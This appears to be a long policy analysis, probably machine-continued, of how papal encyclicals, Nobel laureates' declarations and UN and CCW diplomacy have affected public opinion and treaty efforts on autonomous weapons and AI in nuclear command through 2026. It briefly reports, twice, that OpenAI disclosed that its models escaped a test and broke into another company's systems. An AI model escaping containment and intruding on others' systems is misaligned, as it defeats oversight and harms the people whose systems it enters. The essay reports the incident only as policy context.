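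Both teams worked at the same research centre, which had announced the earlier results under the headline *Pope's Encyclical Did Not Raise Broad Public Concern Over Climate Change*. The two sets of results rest partly on the same interviews, so they should not count as independent findings, even though one headline sounds like a failure and the other like a success.

Random assignment avoids the problem that people who heard about the encyclical may have differed from those who didn't. In a national experiment with 1,212 American adults, researchers briefly exposed a randomly chosen group to Pope Francis and then asked about climate change. This group was more likely to call it a moral issue, and the effect was particularly clear among Republicans. Democrats in the group felt more personally responsible for climate change than other Democrats did. The effects were stronger in people who already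 knew the pope's position, so the exposure may have reminded them of it rather than persuaded them, in which case the effects could fade quickly.

### Why the climate results differ

The researchers measured different things at different times. Li and colleagues interviewed people in the first two weeks, while conservative commentators were attacking the encyclical and Jeb Bush, a Catholic running for president, was saying he did not get his economic policy from the pope. Maibach and colleagues waited until October, after the pope's visit. Li and colleagues suggest that opinion may have moved because news coverage had become less contentious.

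Average belief in global warming can also rise while liberals and conservatives move further apart. Suppose half the population is liberal and half conservative, and belief rises from 80 to 92 per cent among liberals but falls from 44 to 40 per cent among conservatives. The national figure rises from 62 to 66 per cent, as Maibach and colleagues found, while the gap between the groups grows from 36 to 52 points. The subgroup figures are invented, but they show that one researcher could correctly report a gain and another could correctly report polarisation.

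The type of question also matters. A Republican can agree that climate change is a moral issue without accepting that humans cause it or supporting any law against it. *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States?* (Schonfeld and Winter-Levy, 2020) distinguishes leaders who change what people think is true from leaders who change what people think is right. In the paper's data, the Catholics who changed their views after the encyclical were churchgoers, much as the most committed Catholics had responded best to the bishops in the 1980s.

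In *The Pope, Politics, and Climate Change*, Myrick and Comfort tested the messenger's effect more directly by giving 415 people a news story about climate change or poverty, with or without the pope in it. Myrick told Penn State that a public figure helps a subject stand out from others competing for people's attention, but that the response depends on the combination of a person's politics and religion. A coalition can therefore count most on gaining attention, while whether it gains or loses support depends on the audience.

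There is little evidence that the gains lasted. A 2015 YouGov poll found the encyclical about as effective as a January report on rising temperatures from two US government science agencies. That report's effect had soon disappeared.

Military AI may be less divisive than climate change was in 2015, which would give Leo more room to persuade than Francis had. American conservatives had spent years rejecting climate policy before Francis wrote about it, while neither party has an established position in favour of letting software launch missiles. But Leo also criticised the Trump administration's war with Iran, and Republicans who know this could easily treat his views on AI weapons as another attack on their president.

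### When scientists take sides

Scientists can also lose trust by speaking out. In 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president, as did 81 American Nobel laureates. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) measured how the endorsement affected the journal's reputation. In the summer of 2021, Zhang gave half of 4,260 Americans a summary of the endorsement and the other half a notice about *Nature*'s new visual design. He then compared the answers of the 3,885 who preferred either Biden or Donald Trump.

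Trump supporters who read about the endorsement trusted *Nature* far less, rating it 0.85 standard deviations lower on how well informed it was and 0.63 lower on impartiality. These effects are several times larger than any Li and colleagues found for the encyclical. When Zhang offered links to articles on how well vaccines worked against new coronavirus variants, 37 per cent of Trump supporters in the control group asked for *Nature*'s article. Reading about the endorsement lowered that share by 14 percentage points. It also lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general by about 0.15 standard deviations.

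*Nature* gained very little from the endorsement. Biden supporters thought the journal slightly better informed, and hardly anyone changed their mind about either candidate. Zhang ran the experiment nine months after the election, when few people had reason to reconsider, so he may have underestimated how persuasive the endorsement was at the time. Even so, the experiment easily produced a loss of trust in the journal.

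Zhang cites an earlier experiment by Kotcher and colleagues in which climate scientists who argued for a policy lost little or no credibility. The Rome declaration is closer to that case than to *Nature*'s editorial, which endorsed a candidate. The declaration calls for human control of nuclear weapons and mentions no party or country. Leaving out the countries may have protected the laureates' reputation.

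Surprise also matters. Trump supporters who had not expected *Nature* to endorse a candidate lost two to three times as much trust as those who had fully expected it. By this logic, a neutrino physicist who starts giving opinions on AI companies risks losing more trust than a pope who condemns nuclear weapons, since popes have done so for decades.

Campaigns can reduce the risk of putting off one party's supporters by recruiting signatories from both. The Statement on Superintelligence was signed by both Susan Rice and Steve Bannon, so readers in either party could find a familiar ally. This is the most promising way to use signatories as a group signal, but nobody seems to have tested whether readers are reassured by the name from their own side or put off by the name from the other.

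### What nobody has measured about AI

Polls on AI provide more evidence of what people fear than of whom they believe. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024, almost a year before the Chicago assembly, and found that 51 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI. About six in ten had little or no confidence in American companies to develop it responsibly. Warnings from bishops and laureates therefore reach a public that was already uneasy, so they are easier to accept but have fewer minds to change. If a 2026 poll finds that most people are worried about AI, that is not evidence that the campaigns worked.

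Like companies, the clergy have limited public trust. In a Gallup poll from December 2024, only 30 per cent of Americans rated the honesty and ethics of clergy as high or very high. A pope can be trusted much more widely than clergy in general. In 2015, 62 per cent of Americans trusted Pope Francis as a source of information about global warming, according to Climate Access' *The Francis Effect*. Neither result shows whether people would believe Pope Leo on missile warning software.

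No one seems to have surveyed the same people about AI before and after *Magnifica Humanitas*, as Maibach and colleagues did for the climate encyclical. It is now too late to start such a survey, but researchers could still go back to people who happened to answer questions about AI in the spring of 2026. They would have trouble separating the pope's influence from the effect of the July news about OpenAI's escaped models.

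Researchers could still test these appeals with an experiment. They could write a short warning about AI in nuclear command, followed by a request for a treaty. One group would read it without a named author. Other groups would read the same words from a university AI scientist, a company scientist, a physics laureate, a bishop, or a coalition of all four. A control group would read about something else. Comparing the control group with the unsigned version would measure the effect of the argument, and comparing the unsigned version with each individual's version would measure the effect of that person's name. The coalition's version would show whether adding signatories helps once one trusted person has signed.

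Because opponents usually respond to campaigners, all participants would then read an official's reply that nobody could verify such a treaty, and answer the questions again. A month later the researchers would repeat the questions and offer participants a chance to write to their representative. Ideally they would recruit extra churchgoing Catholics and Republicans, the groups whose reactions differed most from other people's in 2015.

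The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. Reliably detecting a difference of five percentage points takes about 1,500 people per group, so an experiment with seven groups needs more than 10,000. Herzog and colleagues had about 240 in each group, enough to detect only shifts of around 12 points or more. A laureate's name on an otherwise identical text is unlikely to have so large an effect, so an experiment with groups that small would probably find no effect even if the name helped.

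### Gross's hope for street protest

David Gross told reporters in Rome that young people would be marching again if they knew the danger. The surveys suggest that such knowledge spreads slowly even with a pope's help. In the two weeks after Francis published his encyclical, 29 per cent of Americans said they had heard of it, although he had far more press coverage than the Rome assembly. Hearing about an appeal changed people's opinions slightly, in a direction that depended on their politics. None of these researchers counted how many people joined a protest.

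The Cold War also fits Gross's account badly. The nuclear freeze march of June 1982 took place eleven months before the bishops published their letter, so the letter cannot have prompted it. Marchers were reacting to Reagan's arms build-up and to talk of fighting a nuclear war. In the 1950s, parents objected to nuclear tests because strontium-90 from the fallout was getting into their children's milk. An AI model that sorts radar data in a command bunker gives people no comparable reason to protest.

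Average opinion is a poor guide to protest because protesters can be a tiny share of the population. The 1982 rally in Central Park is usually estimated to have drawn around a million people, less than half of one per cent of Americans at the time. A survey of 1,200 people would have included about five of them. An appeal could leave nearly everybody unmoved and still produce a crowd that size if it reached the few who were ready to organise. Landrum's finding that Francis excited people who already agreed with him disappointed those who hoped he would convert conservatives, but that effect would be useful to anyone planning a march.

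If young people start marching about AI and nuclear weapons, it will be fairly easy to check whether the laureates influenced them. Sociologists have surveyed demonstrators for decades, and they could ask the marchers where they first heard about the danger and who persuaded them to come.

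## From declaration to treaty talks

Only governments can put an item on the agenda of the United Nations, so a coalition that wants a treaty has to find a government willing to present its demand. The outcome then depends heavily on the forum's rules. The General Assembly adopts resolutions by majority vote, but they are not binding. The 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can write binding law, but they decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal.

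Opponents of autonomous weapons have been working through this process since 2013. The effort on AI in nuclear command is much newer. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject in December 2025, more than seven months before the Rome participants asked for a treaty.

### How killer robots found a sponsor

In 2009 Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with three other academics. They knew the technology and already had most of the arguments that campaigners use today. For three years hardly any large humanitarian organisation took up their cause.

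The political scientist Charli Carpenter studied this period for her book *"Lost" Causes* (2014). She argues that a few well-connected organisations, such as Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross, act as gatekeepers. Smaller groups follow when they adopt a cause, and other causes tend to make little progress. The gatekeepers consider how much harm a problem does, but also whether it fits their existing work, what their allies think and who is bringing it to them. Killer robots sounded like science fiction, and there were no victims to interview. Opponents of infant male circumcision, another of Carpenter's cases, never won over a gatekeeper.

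Human Rights Watch took up autonomous weapons in November 2012 with the report *Losing Humanity*. In April 2013 a group of non-governmental organisations, including Pugwash, launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. Jody Williams, the landmine campaigner and Nobel peace laureate, helped to start it, as did her husband, Stephen Goose, who ran Human Rights Watch's arms division and had worked with her on landmines. This fits Carpenter's theory well, because the roboticists' case was much the same in 2012 as in 2009, but people whom the gatekeepers trusted were now making it.

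In November 2013, seven months after the launch, the CCW's members agreed to hold talks. The campaign was not the only cause. That spring, Christof Heyns had recommended at the UN that states suspend work on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had issued its first policy on autonomy in weapons within days of *Losing Humanity*, so American officials must have been working on the subject for some time. But there is little sign that governments wanted to discuss it with one another before the campaign began.

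Most laureates and clergy signed on after the gatekeepers had chosen the cause, so Carpenter's work implies that their signatures are poor evidence that fame put it on the agenda. Williams is an exception because she was a laureate with a gatekeeper's connections.

### What each group could do

On 12 May 2014, the day before the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, about twenty peace laureates and laureate organisations published a statement supporting a ban. Williams had organised a treaty that the great powers did not want, so she could explain to a sceptical foreign minister how to achieve one. The other laureates brought publicity, as they later did in Chicago, but few of them knew how autonomous weapons would work, and a diplomat could dismiss their concerns as based on films.

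In July 2015, AI researchers made that reply much harder to give. The Future of Life Institute published their open letter at a conference in Buenos Aires, signed by more than a thousand people working on AI and robotics. The signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The researchers wrote that autonomous weapons were years away, not decades, and would become as cheap and common as Kalashnikov rifles. They added that most AI researchers had no interest in building them. Defence ministries hoped to hire these researchers, and a bishop could not have spoken for them, but the ministries evidently found enough people who were willing.

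The researchers also asked for a narrower ban than the campaign did. It would cover "offensive" autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, but would still allow a ship's defences against missiles. Anyone who read only the headlines could have thought that the researchers and the laureates had endorsed the same ban.

The 2014 interfaith declaration gave dozens of religious leaders a shared argument, based on human dignity, that they could take to politicians in their congregations. It is unknown how many did so, and it is hard to find any decision in Geneva that resulted from the declaration.

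Unlike these groups, the Holy See has been a party to the CCW since 1997, so it could submit papers on the same footing as the United States or Russia. Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, who also spoke at the Chicago assembly in 2025, represented it at the May 2014 meeting, where he argued that machines could never replace human moral reasoning. By the end of that week, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Holy See had called for a ban. In 2016 the Holy See submitted a working paper supporting a prohibition.

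Campaigners may attend CCW meetings and speak, but member governments have priority and only they decide. The Holy See is one of the members that decide, and it could veto an agreement. But a veto is useful mainly to governments that are content with the status quo, such as Russia, which can prevent a treaty by refusing to agree. The Holy See cannot use its veto to obtain a treaty.

### Counting the supporters of a treaty

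The CCW's members held informal talks from 2014 to 2016 and set up a group of governmental experts, which began work in 2017. The experts agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. In 2021 a review conference could not agree to negotiate a treaty. In 2023 governments told the experts to formulate "elements of an instrument", but did not specify whether that meant a treaty, voluntary guidelines or something in between.

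Austria meanwhile took the subject to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. On 6 November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons for the third year running, by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Austria and 30 other sponsors asked the CCW's members to complete the experts' elements "with a view to future negotiation". The campaign was disappointed that the sponsors had not asked the Assembly to start negotiations itself, or even to repeat the consultations that 96 states had attended in May. A year later, 163 states voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

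Campaigners can cite several large numbers as evidence of support for a treaty, but these numbers measure different things. The ones below come from the two votes and three other sources. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) is the campaign's briefing for governments. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) is a news report from November, and Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) is an account of the CCW conference that month.

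| States | What they supported | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 163 | A General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons | Autumn 2026 | Stop Killer Robots |
| 156 | The previous year's resolution | November 2025 | Stop Killer Robots |
| 130 | A binding treaty, in principle | August 2026 | Stop Killer Robots |
| 98 | Negotiating a binding treaty, or being open to it | November 2026 | JURIST, from the campaign's count |
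| Over 70 | Negotiations based on the experts' draft | August 2026 | Stop Killer Robots |
| About 12 | Finishing those negotiations within a year | November 2026 | Løvold |

Support falls as the commitment becomes more specific. Part of the drop is because the CCW has 128 members while the UN has 193, and because the campaign has an interest in counting support generously. But a government that wanted only voluntary guidelines could have voted for the 2025 resolution without contradicting its position, so the 156 votes for it are a poor estimate of how many governments would sign a treaty.

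### What the experts kept and what they deleted

The expert group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to diplomats the following week and called it "a monumental result", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. After more than a decade, the governments had agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. They accepted that armies need "control and human judgment" to use such weapons lawfully, and that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

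In the last week the experts also dropped the requirements in earlier drafts that such weapons be reliable and predictable, and that investigators be able to trace how they were used. Norway regretted that the final report no longer included a rule that a human must authorise significant changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Ireland regretted the absence of the reference to ethics and the requirement for a new legal review after a weapon is modified. The Red Cross regretted the absence of a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can predict. Austria blamed "a few delegations" for last-minute changes, without naming them.

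These deletions would matter, for example, if an update let a drone switch targets in flight six months after its makers had tested it and its government's lawyers had approved it. Under the earlier drafts, the lawyers would have had to review the drone again, and a human would have had to approve the switch. A government that followed only the September text could argue that the original approval was enough.

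The fate of traceability is also a small test of the pope's influence. Leo XIV made traceability one of his three requirements for military AI in *Magnifica Humanitas*, less than four months before the experts finished. According to Brazil, every earlier version of the chair's draft, which dates from 2024, referred to traceability, so Leo did not introduce the references, and his support did not keep them in. The Holy See did not speak when diplomats discussed the report that September, though it may have spoken in the general debate the day before.

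Most governments that spoke wanted to move on to negotiations, and Brazil had made a joint appeal for them on behalf of 47 states. The Red Cross representative told delegates that the experts' mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done". Russia praised the report but saw no convincing reason for new restrictions, and said each state should decide for itself what human control involves. The United States asked for more time to discuss how existing law applies. India also wanted the discussions to continue, and warned against stigmatising the technology.

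### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The review conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November and was due to end on Friday. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol (an additional treaty) by 2028. Løvold, who works for the disarmament group Lex International and plainly wanted a treaty, describes what happened to the text behind closed doors.

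By Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats use for wording they have not agreed. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term nobody could explain, then a protocol again, and later "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By then the majority had given up any promise that the result would be binding, but Russia still objected. By half past three "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

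The experts will therefore work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. JURIST reports that the Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended this as a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

The verb "elaborate" can lead to a treaty, though Løvold treats the change of verb as the decisive defeat. In 2019 Russia itself got the General Assembly to set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the convention five years later. Unlike the experts in Geneva, that committee knew it was writing a treaty and could vote if it failed to agree. A state that dislikes the experts' text can reject it in 2028, or accept it on condition that it stays voluntary.

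The conference is evidence against the view that moral appeals can move a reluctant military power. Leo had published his encyclical in May, and in August the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross repeated their joint call for binding rules. Russia's delegates still reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. Appeals may have helped build the majority, but under the CCW's rules a majority could not start negotiations at this conference.

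### Why landmines are a poor model

Williams's earlier campaign got around the same obstacle. When the CCW produced only weak limits on landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere. In December 1997, 122 of them signed a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, without the United States, Russia or China. Many opponents of autonomous weapons hoped to do the same if the talks in Geneva failed.

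The German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer doubt that this will work. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), they argue that the campaign modelled its strategy on earlier humanitarian campaigns, although autonomy is a different kind of problem. Factories can stop making mines and inspectors can count them, but autonomy is something that software allows a weapon to do. A drone that needs a pilot's approval for every strike might choose its own targets after a software update, and no inspector could see the change from outside.

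Landmine campaigners could also point to survivors. Surgeons showed diplomats photographs of amputees, and Princess Diana walked through an Angolan minefield in front of television cameras. In 2013 the campaign against killer robots had no survivors to point to. The landmine campaign also had military support. In 1996 fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, declared that their country could do without anti-personnel mines. It would be difficult to find fifteen who say that about AI now that Ukraine and Russia are both using it in drones.

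Rosert and Sauer recommend that campaigners ask for a duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a type of weapon. In an earlier article, *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), they advised campaigners to put human dignity ahead of the landmine campaign's main argument, that the weapon cannot distinguish a soldier from a child.

The campaign has mostly replied by changing what it asks for. It was already proposing a general duty of meaningful human control together with specific prohibitions in late 2019, before Rosert and Sauer's main critique appeared. Stop Killer Robots still wanted both in August 2026, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It also rejects the idea that the danger is hypothetical, citing autonomous weapons in Ukraine and reports that link military AI to civilian harm in Iran and Gaza. The Gaza case is weaker evidence than it looks,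 because the software proposed targets for officers to approve, and a treaty limited to autonomous weapons might not cover that.

The campaign considers the choice of forum less important than starting negotiations. It has pointed governments to Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of members, 65 of the 128, call a negotiating conference. By the campaign's count, 66 had already said in August that they were ready to negotiate on the experts' draft. But Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt any protocol in the same manner as the original convention, which governments adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia could therefore argue that it regains its veto when the conference votes to adopt a protocol.

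Negotiations could instead take place in the General Assembly or at a separate conference like Canada's. Even governments that want a treaty disagree about leaving Geneva. In September South Africa asked for a mandate to negotiate but warned in the same speech against moving the subject elsewhere. Singapore said that a treaty without the states that develop these weapons would hardly be effective.

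Supporters of the landmine ban can reasonably reply to Singapore that the United States never joined, but stopped exporting anti-personnel mines and hardly used them for decades, which suggests that a treaty can influence governments outside it. That influence has weakened since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2024 the United States agreed to send mines to Ukraine. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) reports that Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have begun leaving the treaty, and that Ukraine has "suspended" its obligations. Governments near Russia that will not keep a ban on a weapon their own generals once thought dispensable are unlikely to accept a ban on drones they expect to rely on.

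### The vote on AI in nuclear command

In October 2025 Mexico introduced the first General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command. The United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the original sponsors as Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico. Ten more countries, including Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland, joined as sponsors later. All six original sponsors belong to the Nuclear Ban Treaty, and two of them, Kazakhstan and Kiribati, were sites of nuclear tests during the Cold War. Austria and Mexico are also among the main advocates of a treaty on autonomous weapons.

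The Assembly adopted the text as resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025, with 118 states in favour, 9 against and 44 abstaining. The full text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has four operative paragraphs.

In the first, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until states eliminate nuclear weapons. In the second, it urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems will stay under human control and will not "autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons. It also called for common understandings and confidence-building measures in existing disarmament forums and put the subject on its agenda for autumn 2026.

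The first paragraph is broader than the Rome participants' sentence on launch because it covers the whole system that produces the warning and carries the order. But the Rome participants went further in asking for a binding treaty.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution. According to United Nations coverage of the session, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained. The Holy See could not vote because it is only an observer in the General Assembly.

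Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, set out the reasons governments gave. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly did. Britain, France and the United States objected that the text did not mention how AI could benefit nuclear command, and China gave a similar reason. Pakistan complained that the sponsors had looked only at command systems and left out other risks involving AI and nuclear weapons. It also said the sponsors had ignored differences in how nuclear-armed states run these systems and how much they disclose.

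The three Western governments were right that the resolution mentions AI's benefits only for verifying disarmament and making it more transparent, not for early warning. But this is a weak reason to vote against it, because nothing in the resolution forbids AI in early warning. A state could give its radar operators the best software available and still comply, as long as humans stayed in control of the system. The resolution also cited Britain and France's own promise of human control, yet both voted against it.

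Mennesson and Harjani think the nuclear-armed states wanted to prevent a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct, which seems the most likely explanation. A government can interpret its own promise or quietly withdraw it, but if the Assembly has demanded the same thing, other governments can ask every year whether it is keeping the promise.

Domestic politics also affected American votes that autumn. A broader resolution on military AI passed the disarmament committee with only five votes against, one of them from the United States. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, notes that the United States had supported a similar text a year earlier. The presidency had since changed hands, and the American delegation now said that the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology.

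### Who influenced the resolution?

The Rome participants cannot have influenced resolution 80/23, because they met seven months later. The Chicago laureates might have, since they asked nuclear-armed states for "meaningful and enhanced" human control in July 2025, three months before Mexico's draft. The sponsors quoted governments' statements, including the one Biden and Xi made in 2024, but no appeal by laureates or clergy. That is weak evidence against the laureates' influence, because diplomats prefer to quote governments, but the dates alone don't show that the laureates influenced the resolution.

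Similar wording is no better as evidence. In May 2026 Leo wrote that no algorithm can make war morally acceptable, and in September Cuba told the diplomats in Geneva that no algorithm could replace legal and ethical obligations. Both may have been repeating a phrase that was already common at the UN, so the similarity doesn't show that Cuba borrowed from the pope. Klare reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the Security Council in September 2025 that humanity's fate "cannot be left to an algorithm". A few weeks later Cameroon said that no algorithm should ever decide humanity's fate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4*.

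### Taking the demand to other conferences

The Assembly had called for work in existing forums, and the most obvious was the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which the five oldest nuclear powers have all joined. Its members were due to hold their review conference in New York in April and May 2026. *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a reference volume for the conference, reprints the demands of resolution 80/23. But NPT members adopt final documents by consensus, and had failed to agree on one in 2015 and 2022. Four of the five nuclear powers had just voted against the resolution, so there was little chance that they would accept its language in a joint text.

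The Assembly had, however, urged governments to publish their own policies, which they can do without consensus. Russia and the United States, which had both voted against the resolution, set out theirs in May 2026. The American promise dated from 2022, so the Assembly cannot have prompted it. The Assembly is more likely to have prompted the Russian statement, but the wording was looser than it had asked for, and Russia may have been responding to the United States rather than to Mexico.

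The members of the Nuclear Ban Treaty could agree on much more, because none of them has nuclear weapons. On 4 December 2026, at the end of a conference in New York, the 75 states that have ratified the treaty called for human control over nuclear weapons because of the risks of AI, according to Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). The nuclear powers did not attend. The Holy See is one of the 75. The call came on the last day of the peace laureates' summit in Rome.

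Those 75 governments could negotiate a treaty among themselves on AI in nuclear command, as they and others did with the ban on nuclear weapons, but none of them has a nuclear command system for the treaty to cover.

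## Whether governments and AI companies have responded

The decisions that would reduce the danger belong to nuclear-armed governments and the companies that build AI models, not to members of the Nuclear Ban Treaty. These governments and companies have made many decisions about AI since the encyclical came out in May 2026, and supporters of the pope and the laureates claim that the campaigns led to some of them.

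### Four tests of attribution

Four questions help to judge whether an appeal influenced a decision. Did the decision come after the appeal? Did it meet the appeal's specific demand? Do the decision-makers cite the appeal, or does it appear in their records? Would other pressures have produced the same decision without the appeal?

Timing alone is weak evidence that a government or company has responded to an appeal, especially in a year as busy as 2026. If a government or company somewhere in the world announces a measure on human control of AI every 20 days on average, at random intervals, the chance that at least one announcement falls in the 30 days after an appeal is 1 − e^(−30/20), or about 78 per cent, even if nobody involved has read the appeal. A decision that meets an unusual demand is much better evidence. If a government adopts a rule that two people must consent to a nuclear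 launch only once in ten years, the chance of a coincidence within 30 days is below 1 per cent. These rates are illustrative, but they suggest that a coalition with a vague demand, such as "responsible" AI, will see many decisions it likes and be unable to show that it influenced any of them.

Citations can overstate or understate a campaign's influence. A politician may quote a pope to please Catholic voters without having changed his own mind, and an official who took an idea from a declaration may present it as the government's own. It is even harder to know what effect other pressures would have had in 2026 without the encyclical. Often the best available method is to compare what the same person said before and after it.

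### Washington after the encyclical

JD Vance, the American vice president and a Catholic, spoke about AI before and after Leo published *Magnifica Humanitas*. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think* (2026), written by a guest at the launch, reports that in May 2025 Vance called the US government "not equipped to provide moral leadership" on AI and said the Catholic Church was. In the week before publication, The Catholic Herald (2026) quoted him as saying that Trump wanted to win the AI race, for the military as well as the economy, and that the administration had found "the right balance" between safety and innovation.

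The encyclical came out on 25 May. The next day Vance called it "profound", though he had not read all of it (National Catholic Register, 2026, *Vice President Vance*). On 28 May, speaking to more than 900 graduating cadets at the Air Force Academy, he agreed with Leo that people should not hand their most important decisions to digital technology (Abuzeid, 2026, *Echoing encyclical, Vance says decisions about life and death*). He concluded that decisions over life and death "must be made by humans and not machines" (Air Force Times, 2026, *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*).

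Vance's speech to the cadets was clearly a response to the encyclical, because he named it three days after it appeared. But the speech changed no rule, and it fitted what he already believed about the Church's role. He also said that Americans wage war "justly", although Leo had just called just war theory outdated. Vance seems to have taken the parts of the encyclical that suited him.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the White House council of science advisers, was more openly selective, praising Leo's attention to human dignity but rejecting his remedy, according to MRC Free Speech America's *David Sacks warns against big government control over AI* (2026). If governments gain sweeping power over AI in the name of safety, he asked, what will stop them from using it to censor and control their citizens? That is a serious objection to some of Leo's proposals, such as the "robust legal frameworks"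 and "independent oversight" that Gulf News' *Pope urges ‘disarming’ of artificial intelligence in major manifesto* (2026) quotes from the encyclical. It hardly applies to his demands about weapons, because a rule that a human must authorise each lethal strike gives a government no new power over its citizens and takes away its power to leave that decision to a machine.

Supporters of Pope Leo XIV claim that his AI encyclical has drawn more than friendly speeches. *Pope Leo XIV’s New AI Encyclical Is Already Making a Dent*, from the sympathetic newsletter Letters from Leo, points out that within days of the encyclical, Trump signed an AI order he had earlier shelved. Because the order already existed, the encyclical is unlikely to be the source of its main contents, but it could have affected when Trump signed. Establishing that would require a record of why he changed his mind. The newsletter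 also describes the pope's ambassador opening a dinner in Washington for more than 400 people from government, technology and universities. The dinner is evidence that the Church can get a hearing, which campaigners need, but not that it has influenced a decision.

*The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*, a commentary from the Washington policy institute CSIS, argues that Pope Leo's encyclical exposed a lack of American leadership, though it concedes that the administration had moved quickly to harmonise regulation. If so, Leo offered leadership that the government did not, but this does not show that he persuaded the government to provide it.

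### Candidates for a response to Rome

The Rome Declaration is dated 16 July, so it cannot have prompted the promises of human control that Britain and France made in 2022 or that Russia and the United States published in May 2026. It could more plausibly have prompted two later decisions.

On 29 September AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The Rome participants had also asked for "robust internal and external evaluations", but as part of a mechanism for slowing AI development. An auditor can confirm that a company follows its safety procedures without slowing its development of AI. The participants also wanted developers to be liable for their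 models' conduct, which is much more expensive than an audit.

No source documents a link between the accord and the Castel Gandolfo declaration, and the accord has another obvious explanation. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems, which gave the administration reason to ask for auditors regardless of the declaration.

The other possible response is the agreement between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November that no major military operation should start without a human involved. It resembles the 2024 pledge by Biden and Xi as closely as it resembles the Rome participants' sentence about launch decisions. Because the Rome participants repeated what the two governments had already said, they will find it very hard to show that they influenced the new agreement.

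### Burnham's call for human control

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check their work, and the technology should be a force for good. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI.

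Burnham's main worry was recursive self-improvement, and his call comes closer to the Rome Declaration on this than anything in Washington does. The declaration says that no government should permit fully automated self-improvement unless somebody can monitor and halt it, and Burnham's first guardrail is about monitoring and intervening. He did not take up the declaration's demands about nuclear weapons.

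In the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne published (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*), Burnham credits his intervention to the government's AI Security Institute, his conversations with the AI companies, and other leaders. The timing fits his account. He spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the Saturday. On the Sunday he received a letter from the institute, which believed, though it was highly uncertain, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He addressed the committee on the Monday. His office's statement mentions neither the pope nor the Rome assembly.

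There were other pressures too. Burnham said public bodies and companies had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and one recent attack had hit the government department that pays benefits. Byrne thought the four principles echoed a report his committee had published two weeks earlier.

Staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind had attended the Rome assembly, but nobody has documented that it influenced Downing Street through the two companies. Both employ researchers who worry about self-improving AI and did not need the assembly to learn about it.

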